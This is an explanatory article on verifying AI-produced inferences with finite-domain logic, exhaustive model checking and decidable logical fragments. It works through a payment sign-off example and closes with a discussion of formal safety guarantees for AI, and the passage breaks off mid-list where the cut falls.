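# Finite-Domain Logic and Exhaustive Checking as a Way to Verify AI Inference

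## What an exhaustive check over a finite domain establishes

Finite-domain checking uses a program to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A person or an AI system writes the premises and the conclusion in a formal language and lists the objects they are about. The program then looks for an arrangement of those objects in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If it finds one, the conclusion does not follow. If it checks every arrangement and finds none, the conclusion follows for those objects. Software engineers have used the technique since the 1990s to find flaws in designs. It now interests people who build AI systems, because a language model can write a long, plausible argument in which a step does not follow. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists contract review, regulatory compliance and clinical guidelines as areas where a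 conclusion has to follow from the stated premises, not just sound right. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and other work in cryptography use "verifiable inference" to mean a proof that a given model computed a given output, which is a different question because a correctly computed output can still be a bad inference.

### Premises, structures and entailment

The premises are the statements an argument starts from, and the claim is the statement that should follow from them. Logicians make "follow" exact by means of structures. A structure is a complete description of one possible situation. It consists of a domain, which is the set of objects that the statements are about, and a full record of which objects stand in which relations. Premises entail a claim if the claim is true in every structure in which all the premises are true. The definition goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski in the 1930s. The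 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* puts the same idea negatively: a valid argument is one without a counterexample, that is, without a structure that makes the premises true and the claim false. (Logicians call a structure that satisfies some statements a "model" of them, a usage best avoided where AI models are also under discussion.)

A "for all" statement, written with ∀, is true in a structure when every object in the domain satisfies the condition. A "there exists" statement, written with ∃, needs only one such object. First-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning about objects, combines these two expressions with "and", "or", "not", "if", names and relations. The same sentence can turn from true to false when the domain or the interpretation of a relation changes, as the Lean community's *Semantics of First Order Logic* points out, so entailment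 has to range over structures.

By this definition, a single counterexample refutes an entailment, but establishing one takes more than a collection of favourable cases. The Open Logic Project's *Reasoning about interpretations* notes that a sentence's truth in ten structures, or even a thousand, does not show that it is true in all of them. Arguments that only make their conclusion likely fail this standard. For example, the next swan may be black even if every swan observed so far has been white.

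### Three officers

Suppose a company's three officers, Abbott, Baker and Cole, sign off payments under two rules: no officer signs off their own payments, and every officer has at least one officer who signs off theirs. An AI system reviews the arrangement and concludes that some pair of officers sign off each other's payments. An auditor would want to know this, because two people who approve each other's spending can collude. Does the conclusion follow from the rules?

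Write S(x, y) for "x signs off y's payments". The two premises and the claim are then:

- ∀x ¬S(x, x)
- ∀y ∃x S(x, y)
- Claim: ∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ S(x, y) ∧ S(y, x))

A structure here is a three-by-three grid with a yes or a no in each of its nine cells, so there are 2⁹ = 512 structures. The first rule puts a no in the three diagonal cells, where an officer is paired with himself or herself. That leaves six free cells and 2⁶ = 64 structures. Under the second rule, each officer's signatories are either one of the two colleagues or both, so each of the three officers has three options, which leaves 3³ = 27 structures.

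A short argument settles most of the 27 structures without inspecting them one at a time. Three officers form only three pairs, so if four or more sign-offs are in force, some pair must have them in both directions, and the claim holds. That leaves the eight structures with exactly three sign-offs, one for each officer. In six of these, two officers sign for each other and one of the two also signs for the third. In the other two, the sign-offs run in a circle: Abbott for Baker, Baker for Cole and Cole for Abbott, or the reverse.

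| Sign-offs in force | Structures that satisfy both rules | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 25 | 2 |

The two one-way loops are counterexamples, so the premises do not entail the claim. The claim may still be true, because Abbott and Baker may well sign for each other at the real company. The claim holds in 25 of the 27 arrangements, but this does not make it 93 per cent likely, because there is no reason to assume the arrangements are equally probable. For example, a company that worries about collusion might have chosen a one-way loop on purpose.

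Suppose a third premise is added: Abbott signs off for both of the others. Twelve of the 27 structures satisfy it, and all twelve contain a mutual pair, because Abbott signs for whoever signs for Abbott. This time the check covers every case and finds no counterexample, which proves that the three premises guarantee a mutual pair among these three officers.

A computer usually does this check by grounding, which means replacing each statement about "all" or "some" objects with its instances for the listed objects. The instances of a "for all" statement are joined by "and", and those of a "there exists" statement by "or". For Abbott, the second rule becomes "Abbott signs for Abbott, or Baker signs for Abbott, or Cole signs for Abbott", and the other two people get matching clauses. The result is a formula in nine true/false variables, one for each cell of the grid. The program adds the negation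 of the claim and passes everything to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the whole formula true or establishes that none exist. *Automating First-Order Relational Logic* (Jackson, 2000) describes this scheme for Alloy, a language for software designs. If the solver finds values, Alloy's analysis tool turns them back into a structure that the designer can read, which in the signing example would be one of the loops.

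Random testing can easily miss what this search finds. A tester who draws ten of the 27 arrangements at random, with repeats allowed, misses both loops about 46 per cent of the time. If the tester instead fills in the whole grid by coin flips, only 2 of the 512 possible grids are loops, and a hundred draws miss both about 68 per cent of the time. Real designs have far more structures than this, and Jackson's later article *Alloy* (2019) argues for running all small cases because random sampling covers so little of the space that subtle flaws escape it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recalls that he allowed an exception in the same essay, since tests do amount to a proof when the possible inputs are finite in number and the tester tries them all.

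Language models that reason in prose tend to go wrong at this step. Zhang and colleagues gave seven frontier models from the summer of 2026 a set of 195 logic problems in Chinese, most of them with several sub-questions. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, got every sub-question right on 77.6 per cent of the problems. Between 50 and 64 per cent of each model's errors came from either leaving out valid cases or including invalid ones. Six of the seven models left out valid cases at least 2.4 times as often as they included invalid ones. Another language model classified the errors, so the exact shares may be somewhat inaccurate, but nearly every model showed the same pattern of ruling out possibilities too early, which is also the mistake a reviewer makes by overlooking the two loops.

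### Why the domain has to be fixed

All of this depends on the list of three names. Without such a limit, a program would have to consider companies of every size, including infinite ones, and no program can answer every question of that kind. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the general problem in 1928. They wanted a procedure that takes any first-order formula and determines, in finitely many steps, whether it is true in every structure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, Turing in *On Computable Numbers* (1936). First-order entailment is therefore called undecidable, which means that no procedure always stops with the right yes or no.

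Turing's argument works by translation. For each computing machine Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine at some point prints a zero. A general method for recognising provable formulas would therefore also recognise the machines that ever print a zero, and Turing had already shown that no method can do that. Church reached the result by another route. Both proofs concern provability. They carry over to truth in every structure because of a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1929: any first-order formula that is true in every structure has a proof. (Church had scruples about this last step, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*, because Gödel's proof is not constructive.)

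By Gödel's completeness theorem, every valid entailment has a finite proof, so a program that generates all proofs in turn will eventually find it. But a mathematician who fails to find a proof cannot tell whether none exists or they missed it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains. A second search, through structures with one object, then two, then three, and so on, will find any finite counterexample, but some invalid claims have only infinite ones. *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (Elad and Shoham, 2026) describes how verification tools can get stuck looking for a counterexample they cannot find, leaving the user with nothing to act on.

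Even simple premises can require an infinite counterexample. Suppose that every officer has someone more senior, that anyone senior to your senior is also senior to you, and that nobody is senior to themselves. No finite company fits this description, because climbing through the ranks would eventually lead back to someone already passed, who would then be senior to themselves. The whole numbers do fit it, if "senior" means "greater". So a program that tries larger and larger finite companies will never find one that fits, and a program that looks for a contradiction in the premises will never find a contradiction either.

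A fixed finite domain removes the difficulty. With n listed objects, a relation between two objects can be written as a table of n² true-or-false cells, so there are 2 to the power n² possible relations. A language with finitely many relations therefore has finitely many structures over those objects, and a program can work out whether any statement is true in each structure by running through the objects. The procedure always stops with the right answer, although the number of structures grows quickly (adding a fourth officer raises it from 512 to 65,536). The size of the domain must be fixed in advance, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that truth in all finite structures, with no limit on their size, is also undecidable.

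Jackson's 2019 article presents the bound as one of several possible sacrifices. A designer can instead use a weaker language that is decidable over domains of any size, or give up full automation and help construct a proof, which a program can check without a decision procedure. Alloy keeps the rich language and the automation, but it exhaustively checks domains only up to a maximum size, called the scope, which the user chooses.

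### What else must hold before anyone can trust the answer

When a program reports that some premises entail a claim, a person should rely on the claim only if the premises are true, the translation into formulas is faithful, the domain is right, and the search is correct. A correct search establishes only entailment within the bound. These four conditions are worth keeping separate, both in the system's design and in the user's mind. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a program that records the extracted claims, the grounded relations and the solver's result separately, so that a reviewer can tell whether an answer came from the language model's translation, the grounding or the search.

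Nothing in that record shows whether the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequence opens with this argument: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it does charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The argument is valid, but a generous scholarship scheme would make its first premise false. Similarly, the staff handbook may forbid officers to approve their own payments while the payment software lets them do it, so someone has to check the software.

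Translation errors are harder to notice, because the program still gives an exact answer, but to the wrong question. Suppose the rule that everyone has at least one signatory, ∀y ∃x S(x, y), is translated with its quantifiers accidentally swapped. The resulting formula, ∃x ∀y S(x, y), means that one officer signs for everyone, including themselves, which contradicts the rule against signing for oneself. The number of structures that satisfy the premises falls from 27 to zero. By the standard definition, contradictory premises entail every claim, since no structure can be a counterexample. A tool that doesn't check for contradictory premises would therefore report that the AI system's conclusion about mutual sign-offs follows. The software by Zhang and colleagues avoids this by reporting that a conclusion necessarily follows only if at least one structure satisfies the premises. Any system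 of this kind should run the same test, which catches contradictory translations but not the many wrong ones that are consistent.

If two independent translations of a problem give the same answer, that is only weak evidence that either translation is faithful to the text. To produce reference answers for their problems, Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents from different companies translate each problem independently, ran solvers on both versions, and then had a human expert audit the results with an AI assistant. Among the questions where the two answers initially agreed, both translations needed correction in 27 per cent, and the source text was ambiguous in another 14 per cent. These are not error rates for the answers, because a corrected translation may give the same answer.

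The domain can be wrong even when every formula is right. With only two officers, exactly one structure satisfies the original two rules, the one in which the two sign for each other, so the claim about a mutual pair is entailed. Adding the third officer makes the loops possible, and the claim is no longer entailed. A check over the list of officers is complete if the company has exactly those officers. But if the claim is about any company that adopts the rules, the check covers only companies up to the chosen size, and a larger one may still hold a counterexample, as Jackson explicitly notes in the 2000 paper. Software can catch some mismatches between the formulas and the list. The program in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* rejects a translation that names an unknown object or assigns a value outside the domain, but such a test does not detect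 an officer missing from both the formulas and the list.

Finally, the search has to work as intended. A program may ground a rule wrongly, contain a bug, or stop early and return a partial list of cases as if it were complete. The software behind *HyperLogic* refuses incomplete lists, and the paper checks its solvers against plain enumeration on small problems. *HyperLogic* also notes that Ganak, one of its tools for counting structures, guarantees an exact count only with high probability. Such problems matter less when the search finds a counterexample, because anyone can quickly check that a reported loop satisfies the two rules and contains no mutual pair. A report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this easily unless the solver also produces a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a smaller, separate program can check.

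## Which claims a finite-domain language can and cannot state

An AI system that reviews a company's payment rules can produce conclusions of very different kinds. "Nobody approves a payment that they requested" turns into a formula almost word for word. "No chain of approvals leads back to its starting point" takes more care, and "the arrangement is honest" has no formula until someone decides what honesty requires. It pays to sort such claims before formalising any of them, because a solver returns a definite answer even when the formula misses the point. Five questions do most of the sorting:

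1. Can someone list every object that the claim is about? Current officers, yes; future employees, no.
2. Does the claim concern this list only, or lists of every size? A company checking its own rules needs one list, but a vendor shipping the same rules to every customer needs more.
3. Does the claim involve a chain of unlimited length, a comparison of numbers or an unlimited stretch of time?
4. Does the claim rest on the absence of a record? "Baker has no conflict of interest" often means only that nobody has recorded one.
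5. Would two competent people who knew all the facts agree on whether each term applies? They would agree about "signed" but perhaps not about "harmed".

A claim can be formalised directly if it is about listed objects, uses clear terms, involves no chains of unlimited length and does not rely on missing records. Other claims need rewording, a richer language or a human decision.

### What a fixed list makes possible

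Once the list is fixed, a formula exists for every possible property of the structures. With three officers and the relation S ("signs off payments for"), there are 512 structures. Nine short statements, one for each cell of the grid, describe any one of them completely. The formula for a property joins the descriptions of all the structures that have it with "or". *Herbrand Logic* (Hinrichs and Genesereth, 2006) proves the general result. If a language has finitely many names, and "all" and "some" range over the named objects only, it has exactly the expressive power of propositional logic, the logic of true/false variables. The proof excludes function symbols such as "the manager of", which would generate new names without end (the manager of the manager of Abbott, and so on).

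The list can be long. Of the 512 grids, 296 contain a pair of officers who sign for each other, so the list version of that property has 296 descriptions and 2,664 statements, while a formula with quantifiers takes one line. Some properties have no short version in any notation. Five officers give about 33.5 million structures, and each set of structures is a different property. There are far fewer short texts than properties, so more than half of these properties need a description of about 33.5 million bits, or four megabytes. People rarely want to state properties without a pattern, but a particular claim may still have no compact formula.

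A formula written for a domain of one size may also fail when the domain grows. Suppose an auditor asks whether a chain of sign-offs leads from x to y. For three officers, S(x, y) ∨ ∃z (S(x, z) ∧ S(z, y)) is correct, because two steps are always enough. If the company hires a fourth officer, Dunn, the formula misses a chain from Abbott through Baker and Dunn to Cole. A program can generate a longer formula whenever the list changes, so this limitation matters little for a system that always works from a current list. It matters when one formula has to work for every size, as in a published standard or a general proof.

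### Chains, counts and unlimited time

Libkin (2012) illustrates the problem in *Elements of Finite Model Theory* with a company database that records each employee's immediate manager. First-order logic can define "manager's manager" and "manager's manager's manager", using one more quantifier for each level. But no single first-order formula that works for companies of all sizes can define "everyone above this employee", state that the hierarchy contains no cycles, or state that two managers have equally many direct reports. Ronald Fagin proved the result about chains of managers in 1974.

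Writing down a formula for a property shows that one exists. Showing that none exists is harder, and Krötzsch (2025), in *Database Theory*, names comparison games and locality theorems as the two main tools for doing so. A comparison game is played on two structures by two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. In each round, Spoiler picks an object in either structure and Duplicator picks one in the other. Duplicator wins if, at the end, the objects picked in one structure are related to each other exactly as their counterparts in the other are. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Roland Fraïssé showed that Duplicator can always win a k-round game exactly when no sentence with at most k levels of nested quantifiers is true in one structure and false in the other.

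This game shows that no single sentence can state, for committees of every size, that a committee has an odd number of members. Suppose one committee has ten members and another has eleven, with no relations among the members. Duplicator picks someone new whenever Spoiler does, and returns to the matching earlier choice whenever Spoiler returns to one. Ten rounds use at most ten people from either committee, so Duplicator always has a reply and wins. Therefore, no sentence with ten levels of quantifiers separates the two committees. By the same argument, no sentence with k levels separates committees of k and k + 1. Ranking the members by seniority doesn't remove this limit, because Duplicator also wins k rounds on rankings of 2ᵏ − 1 and 2ᵏ people.

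First-order logic has no formula for "a chain of sign-offs leads from x to y". In one company of sixty officers, the sign-offs form a single ring. In another, they form two separate rings of thirty. A chain leads from every officer to every other only in the first company. Yet each officer's surroundings are identical in both companies for thirteen steps in either direction, and a formula with three levels of quantifiers cannot depend on anything further away. More quantifiers extend that distance, but longer rings make the companies indistinguishable again. A formula for chains, with "for all x and y" added in front, would distinguish the companies at every ring length, which is impossible. Özçep (2020), in *Finite Model Theory*, calls this limit on distance locality and treats it as fundamental to first-order logic.

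Recursion removes the obstacle. Datalog, a rule language for databases, defines chains in two lines:

- Reach(x, y) if S(x, y)
- Reach(x, y) if S(x, z) and Reach(z, y)

A Datalog program applies its rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. If Abbott signs for Baker, Baker for Cole and Cole for Dunn, the first pass produces those three pairs. The second adds Abbott–Cole and Baker–Dunn, the third adds Abbott–Dunn, and the fourth adds nothing, so the program stops. The same two lines work for a company of any size, and the running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data.

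The same two rules are weaker in an ordinary first-order solver. They require certain pairs to be in Reach, but they remain true if Reach contains extra pairs, even all of them. The solver will therefore report that "no chain leads from Dunn to Abbott" does not follow, even though the recorded sign-offs contain no such chain. Datalog takes the smallest relation that satisfies the rules, a condition that first-order logic cannot in general express. Alloy, the design language described earlier, avoids this problem with a built-in operator for chains. Its analyser can expand the operator because the scope limits the length of the chains.

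Counting requires a separate extension to first-order logic. Libkin shows how SQL, the standard database language, uses a count function to compare the sizes of two managers' teams. A count function alone still cannot define chains on structures without a built-in order. In the ring example, both companies have sixty officers in identical surroundings, so counting officers by their surroundings gives the same results for both.

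If a system has finitely many states, a claim about unlimited time, such as "it never enters a forbidden state", can be checked by following chains of transitions up to a fixed length. A controller with ten on/off settings has 1,024 states. A shortest route to a forbidden state never visits a state twice, so if the controller can reach one, it can do so within 1,023 steps. Checking 1,023 steps therefore covers all time. But if the state can grow without limit, as with a counter or a conversation of any length, no fixed number of steps is enough. Such claims usually need induction, a proof that the property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. Hinrichs and Genesereth show that adding function symbols to their language, which allows unlimited objects, lets it express the arithmetic of whole numbers. No procedure can then find all the entailments that hold.

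### Two exact measures of richer languages

Two theorems establish exactly how much certain extensions add. Fagin's theorem, also from 1974, concerns existential second-order logic, in which a formula may begin with "there exists a relation such that". Over finite structures, this language defines exactly the properties in NP, which are those for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly. For example, if a company can divide its officers into three teams so that nobody signs for a teammate, the division itself is the evidence. The language can also define parity, since a committee has an even number of members if there exists a relation that pairs each member with exactly one other.

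By the Immerman–Vardi theorem of 1982, first-order logic with a fixed-point operator, a general form of Datalog's recursion, can define exactly the polynomial-time decidable properties of structures whose objects are ordered. The logic needs the order even to define parity (whether the number of objects is odd or even), which it does by stepping through the objects and alternating between "odd" and "even". When a domain is given as a list, a builder can supply the list's order to the solver as one more relation.

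Both theorems describe what a single formula can express across all finite sizes. They help sort claims because a programmer often knows how hard a property is to test before knowing how to formalise it. If a fast program could test the claim, recursion over an ordered list can state it. If the claim is that some suitable plan or division exists, and any proposed one is easy to check, "there exists a relation" can state it. At one fixed size, plain formulas can already express everything, so the extensions add only brevity.

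### When finiteness changes the meaning

Some claims are easy to write in a finite-domain language, but limiting them to a finite domain changes whether they can all be true. For example, the earlier premises about seniority were that "outranks" is transitive, nobody outranks themselves, and everyone is outranked by someone. The whole numbers satisfy all three if "outranks" is read as "is greater than", but no finite company does.

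There are 19 strict orders on three officers, meaning transitive relations in which nobody outranks themselves. In one of them nobody outranks anybody, and in six there is a single ranked pair. In three, one officer outranks the other two, in another three, two officers outrank the third, and in the remaining six, all three are ranked in a line. Every one of the 19 has at least one officer with nobody above, so none satisfies the premise that everyone has a superior. The same is true of the 219 strict orders on four officers and the 4,231 on five.

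A finite checker therefore has no case to test and vacuously approves every claim, as it would with contradictory premises. It approves both "Abbott outranks Baker" and "Abbott does not outrank Baker", although neither follows in unrestricted logic. The test recommended earlier, which requires at least one structure that satisfies the premises, catches this fault. But raising the domain size won't fix it, because no finite structure satisfies the premises.

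It is better to ask what the author meant. Sentences of this kind are common in policies, such as "every manager reports to a more senior manager" or "every decision is open to appeal before a higher body." Their authors usually mean to exempt whoever is at the top. Suppose the corrected premise says that everyone except Abbott has someone who outranks them. Three of the 19 orders now satisfy it, and Abbott outranks both colleagues in all three, so the checker approves "Abbott outranks Baker" for a substantive reason.

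Even this approval depends on finiteness. In an infinite domain, Baker and Cole could be on an endless ladder of ranks while Abbott stands apart, outranking nobody. Everyone except Abbott would have a superior, but Abbott would not outrank Baker. This structure is a counterexample in unrestricted logic, but a finite checker never considers it. The consistency test does not catch this either, because some finite structures satisfy the premises. The approval is correct for a real company, since companies are finite. If the objects were moments in time or version numbers, the approval would rest on a false premise. "The domain is finite" should therefore appear among the written premises, so that a reviewer can check it.

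### What a list adds to the premises

A program that works from a list may apply up to three further premises that nobody wrote down. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, identifies them as the assumptions that turn a database into a theory of first-order logic. For the three officers they are:

- Domain closure: the listed individuals are the only ones, ∀x (x = Abbott ∨ x = Baker ∨ x = Cole).
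- Unique names: different names stand for different individuals, so Abbott ≠ Baker, Abbott ≠ Cole and Baker ≠ Cole.
- Closed world: a positive fact that does not follow from the records is false.

Suppose the records show only that Abbott signs for Baker and Baker signs for Cole. The other seven cells of the grid are open, so 128 structures remain and "Cole does not sign for Abbott" does not follow. Under the closed-world assumption, all seven cells are "no", so only one structure remains and the claim follows. The checks of the officers' payment rules used domain closure and unique names but left the sign-offs open. Hinrichs and Genesereth find the same two assumptions in deductive databases, constraint solving, logic programming and formal verification. Databases and Datalog normally add the closed-world assumption as well.

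Domain closure fails when a text mentions people without naming them. Hinrichs and Genesereth give an example in symbols that can be read as two premises, "Abbott has passed vetting" and "someone has not passed vetting". These are compatible in ordinary first-order logic, but they contradict each other if Abbott is the only name on the list. Adding a second name makes them compatible again. A system that builds its list from the names in a document will have this problem whenever the document mentions "a contractor" or "another employee". Adding a placeholder name for each such person fixes the simple cases.

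The unique-names assumption is risky where one person can hold two accounts. A rule that two people must approve each payment then looks satisfied when one employee has approved it from both accounts.

The closed-world assumption suits records that someone keeps complete, such as a payroll or an access-control list, but not a doctor's notes, where an allergy may be missing because nobody asked about it. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* notes that plain rules of the form "this fact holds if those facts hold" can never entail that a fact is false, so every negative answer from such a rule base depends on the assumption. The risk of a wrong answer is greater when a language model extracts the facts, because the solver treats anything the model overlooks as false and reasons correctly from a wrong premise.

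In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion, but under the closed-world assumption, learning that Cole signs for Abbott overturns the earlier conclusion that Cole does not. Reiter (1977) showed in *On Closed World Data Bases* that the assumption can even produce contradictions. If the records show only that Abbott or Baker signs for Cole, neither sign-off follows by itself, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the records. Reiter proved that this cannot happen with Horn databases, which exclude such "or" statements. A careful designer applies the assumption to one relation at a time and notes who vouches that each record is complete.

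### Safety claims about the physical world

Safety claims about AI often combine these difficulties. They concern people whom nobody has listed, effects over long periods, and terms such as "harm". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for proving such claims. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In terms of entailment, the world model is part of the premises and the specification is the claim. Without a world model, a verifier could check only how outputs relate to inputs. It could establish, for example, that a reply contains no item from a list of banned instructions, but not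 what happens to the person who reads it.

Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases, a problem that even a perfect world model would not solve. A formula can still contain Harm(x) as an ordinary relation, and the solver will try every possible table for it. If no premise restricts the relation, "no reply does harm" does not follow, since some structures mark a reply as harmful. A designer can supply a definition, such as "a reply does harm if it recommends more than the listed maximum dose". The solver can then settle the claim, but only under that definition. A reply that recommends a dangerous combination of two drugs, each below its maximum dose, would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies tend to diverge from their intended meaning when a capable system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. "Honest"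 is even harder to handle, because verifying that a system never asserts what it believes to be false would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

Andrew Dickson's main objection to the proposal is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the serious threats occur in a physical world that nobody can model closely enough. In Dickson's example of current practice, engineers exhaustively checked the design of the Perseverance Mars lander's landing computer. This excluded certain design errors but did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, and notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly notes in the talk *Formal Verification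 is Overrated* that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. Dickson adds that a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine does not show that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof.

Nora Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's central reply is that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, it can leave the exact temperature open if it is right that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Such a model admits more structures than the situations that can really occur. A claim that is true in all of them is also true in the real situation, but fewer claims follow than from an exact model. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the reply, doubts that anyone can build models loose enough to be sound and tight enough to prove anything useful. This worry is the reverse of the "outranks" problem, where every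 claim followed because no structure satisfied the premises. Here, the concern is that almost every structure would satisfy the premises, so hardly any claims would follow.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of the objection by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also bound how much model error weakens a proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The formula supports Dickson's view that guarantees about physical behaviour will be approximate and short-lived, unless the model is extremely accurate. Ammann accepts short horizons and proposes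 re-verifying the system regularly. A monitor would compare observations with the model and hand control to a simpler backup when they diverge. The proof assumes that the model is accurate, and the monitor tests that assumption, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in objecting that such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

The two sides are closer on some claims than the dispute suggests. Ammann concedes that chatbots are a poor fit, since natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, explains in a comment that the DNA synthesis safeguard would restrict the machine to a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, and was never meant to work out which sequences are dangerous. A finite-domain language can state that every sequence the machine produces is on the list, but not that every sequence on the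 list is harmless, which remains the board's responsibility. Dickson's question about whether the machine matches its description also remains open.

Proponents have since begun by building software. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems because general models were likely to acquire the same skills anyway. It names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the revised plan of May 2026, which moves £18 million into tools for modelling and proof and focuses first on cybersecurity. An earlier American defence programme provides a good precedent. Its verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained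 attack by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

The stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the faster feedback in information technology, so the change is only weak evidence that Dickson was right about the physical world. The plan still covers power grids and medical devices, and mathematical models that are not limited to finite or discrete states. It also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof refers to the system in use. For now, it is reasonable to ask a verifier to check that a firewall forwards no packet that breaks specified rules, but not that an assistant never harms a user.

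| Claim | Can a finite-domain language state it? | Smallest extension that admits it |
|---|---|---|
| Some pair of listed officers sign for each other | Yes | None needed |
| The same, for companies of every size | The formula carries over, but a check covers only sizes up to its bound | A general proof |
| A chain of sign-offs leads from Abbott to Cole | Yes at a fixed size, with a longer formula for each larger size | An operator for chains, which Datalog's recursion provides |
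| The committee has an odd number of members | Yes at a fixed size, but not with one formula for all sizes | A counting operator |
| The officers can form three teams with no sign-offs inside a team | Yes at a fixed size, but not with one formula for all sizes | "There exists a relation such that" |
| A system with finitely many states never enters a forbidden one | Yes, for a fixed number of steps | An operator for chains, applied to the states |
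| A system whose state can grow without limit never enters a forbidden one | No | Induction |
| No contractor has access, where nobody has listed the contractors | No | Placeholder names, or a domain that is not closed |
| Baker has no conflict of interest, because none is on record | Only with an added premise | The closed-world assumption for that one record |
| The assistant is honest | No | A definition that people accept, which no logic supplies |
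| The machine will not harm anyone | No | A definition of harm and a sound world model |

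## Choosing a decidable fragment

A solver's result for a claim about three listed officers may not hold for a company with thirty. Anyone who needs an answer for companies of every size has to give up part of first-order logic, because no program can decide entailment for all of it. A fragment is what remains of a logical language after some of its constructions are forbidden. Logicians have looked for decidable fragments since the 1920s, and eight languages cover most practical needs.

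### What each language forbids

Propositional logic has only true/false variables, and grounding turns a formula about listed objects into a propositional one. Datalog consists of "if" rules that each conclude a single fact. The Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class, usually called EPR for "effectively propositional", allows "there exists" followed by "for all" but not the reverse order, and has no function symbols. Description logics define classes by their members' relations to other things, for example "an officer whose every signatory is an auditor". The two-variable fragment allows quantifiers in any order but only the variables x and y, which a formula may reuse. The guarded fragment allows more variables, but some relation must link the variables under each quantifier, as in "for all x and y such that x signs for y". Linear arithmetic and bit-vectors concern numbers, and solvers handle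 their quantifier-free versions best.

EPR can state some rules that the two-variable and guarded fragments cannot, and vice versa. "Every officer has someone who signs off their payments" has the form ∀y ∃x S(x, y), which EPR forbids and the other two allow. EPR allows "Outranks is transitive", but the other two cannot state it because it needs three variables and no single relation contains all three. All the rules about the three officers fit the two-variable fragment, so a decision procedure for that fragment can settle the claim about a mutual pair for companies of every size.

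| Language | What it forbids | What it can still state | Worst-case cost | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Quantifiers and relations | Any claim about one listed domain, after grounding | NP-complete | CaDiCaL, Kissat |
| Datalog | "Or" and "there exists" in conclusions, functions | Chains and other recursive definitions | Polynomial in the data for fixed rules, exponential if the rules grow too | Soufflé, some databases |
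| EPR | "There exists" after "for all", functions | Orderings, exclusions, named exceptions | NEXPTIME-complete | Z3, iProver, Vampire |
| Description logics | Relations among three or more things, most loops | Class definitions, "every officer has a signatory" | EXPTIME-complete for the basic language ALC, polynomial for the smaller EL | HermiT, ELK |
| Two-variable fragment | A third variable, functions | Any pattern between pairs, but not transitivity | NEXPTIME-complete | General provers, few dedicated tools |
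| Guarded fragment | Quantifiers without a guard, functions | Rules about objects that a relation already links | 2EXPTIME-complete | General provers, few dedicated tools |
| Quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic | Quantifiers, products of two unknowns | Budgets, limits and deadlines | NP-complete | Z3, cvc5 |
| Quantifier-free bit-vectors | Quantifiers, numbers of unlimited size | Exact machine arithmetic, including overflow | NP-complete for fixed widths, NEXPTIME-complete in general | Bitwuzla, Z3 |

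The complexity given for each fragment is that of finding a counterexample or ruling one out, except for Datalog, where it is that of deriving a fact. For NP-complete problems, every known method takes exponential time on some inputs, but checking a counterexample is quick. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time on some inputs. For NEXPTIME-complete problems, the counterexample may be exponentially large, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems can need time that is an exponential of an exponential.

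Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to how hard a particular job will be. For EPR, counting the variables in each rule is more useful. A rule with three variables has 27 instances over three names and a million over a hundred. A rule with six variables has a trillion over a hundred names, so splitting one long rule into several short ones can help more than shortening the list of names.

### Why a few objects are enough for EPR

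EPR has a property that makes a finite check conclusive for domains of every size. An EPR formula has the form ∃z₁…∃zₘ ∀x₁…∀xₙ ψ, where ψ contains no quantifiers. Suppose that the formula uses k names and that some structure, perhaps an infinite one, makes it true. The following steps shrink that structure:

1. Choose m objects that make the "there exists" part true. These are the witnesses.
2. Mark the witnesses and the named objects, which makes at most m + k marked objects. If there are none, mark any one object, because a domain cannot be empty.
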